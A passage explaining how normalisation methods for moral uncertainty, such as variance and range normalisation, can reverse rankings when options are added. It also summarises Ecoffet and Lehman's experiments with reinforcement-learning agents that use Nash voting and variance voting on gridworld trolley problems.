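Variance normalisation lacks this protection. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) under two theories with credences of 0.51 and 0.49. The first option wins under both range and variance normalisation. Adding a copy of it raises the standard deviation under the first theory from 0.47 to 0.5 and lowers it under the second from 0.47 to 0.43, so the option scoring (0, 1) now wins under variance normalisation. The ranges don't change, so range normalisation still selects the first option. A measure that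 split an option's weight among its copies would prevent this reversal, as it does for the Borda count.

Later work supports the rule and shows what it assumes. Börgers and Choo give a simpler proof under somewhat different conditions, and correct a claim Dhillon and Mertens made about one of their axioms. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from the principle that society should be indifferent when two people's opposing preferences are equally strong and nobody else has a preference. They measure strength on the 0-to-1 scale, and acknowledge that using it to compare people is a moral judgement. Applied to theories, this judgement would mean that the gap between best and worst matters equally under each, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deny.

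### Agents that learn to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman, who did their work at Uber AI Labs, trained reinforcement-learning agents on trolley problems in a gridworld, a small grid on which the agent moves one square at a time. They compared two ways of combining theories:

- **Nash voting.** Each theory has an equal budget of votes, which it can spend for or against any action at each step. The agent multiplies the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman trained a separate network to vote for each theory, in competition with the other.
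- **Variance voting.** The agent learns how much choice-worthiness each theory assigns to the future after each action. It normalises these values, weights them by credence and picks the action with the highest total.

Variance voting averages each theory's variance over the situations the agent meets, so it falls between narrow and broad normalisation. In training, the number of people on the main track, X, varied from 1 to 10.

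| Dilemma | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the trolley to hit one person instead of X | Follows the theory with more credence, whatever X is | Switches more readily as X rises |
| Push a man to stop the trolley, switch it to hit two people, or do nothing | Almost never switches | Switches when the credences are similar |
| Switch, do nothing or cause doomsday | Same choices as without doomsday | Often does nothing where it had switched |

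Neither theory ever favours doomsday, yet adding it changes which option variance voting chooses, which is a clear rank reversal in a trained agent. The effect's size can be roughly estimated by treating the dilemma as a single decision in which X, the number of people on the track, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. With ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to switch rises from 37% to 78% when doomsday is added.

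An action that one theory ranks highly can have a similar effect. In the dilemma with the large man, pushing him scores −1 under utilitarianism and −4 under deontology, while switching scores −2 and −1. By the same rough calculation, with ten people on the track, the agent prefers switching to doing nothing at any utilitarian credence above 14%. Without the option of pushing, the threshold would be 35%. At a credence of 25%, the agent would switch only because pushing is possible, even though it wouldn't push. The option of pushing stretches the deontological scale and so weakens the deontological objection to switching.

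Removing doomsday before normalising would work in this case, because both theories rank it last. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that even a tiny credence in a third theory that favoured it would put it back in the option set. They suggest computing variances only from actions the agent takes, but leave this for later work.

Nash voting avoided the reversal here, and Ecoffet and Lehman speculate, without proof, that it satisfies independence in general. But it has drawbacks. A theory with slightly more credence can put its whole voting budget on its favourite action, which rules out compromise. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without a new budget, it began to save votes for the more serious one, so its response to the stakes depended on what decisions might come next. Training was also often unstable.

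Future actions matter for variance voting too. In another dilemma, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. With Q-learning, a standard training method, it often lied and then didn't push. That is no better than doing nothing under utilitarianism, which gives the lie itself no weight, and worse under deontology. Q-learning values each action as if the theory's preferred action will follow, so the lie won utilitarian support, but pushing then lost the vote. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by training each theory's values on the actions the agent would actually take.

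Even with that fix, the variances depend on the agent's choices, because those choices determine which situations it meets. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which two theories have equal credence and disagree about the first move. Whichever move the agent makes, the resulting variances favour the other move, so training never settles. This didn't happen in their experiments.

In these small experiments, Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the payoffs by hand, ran each training set-up once and plotted which action the agent chose. Where training was unstable, they showed the plot they judged closest to equilibrium. The results are enough to show that a trained agent can reverse its choice because of an action it would never take. How often this would happen with realistic actions depends on how theories score extreme actions, and a score such as −300 for doomsday has no agreed basis.
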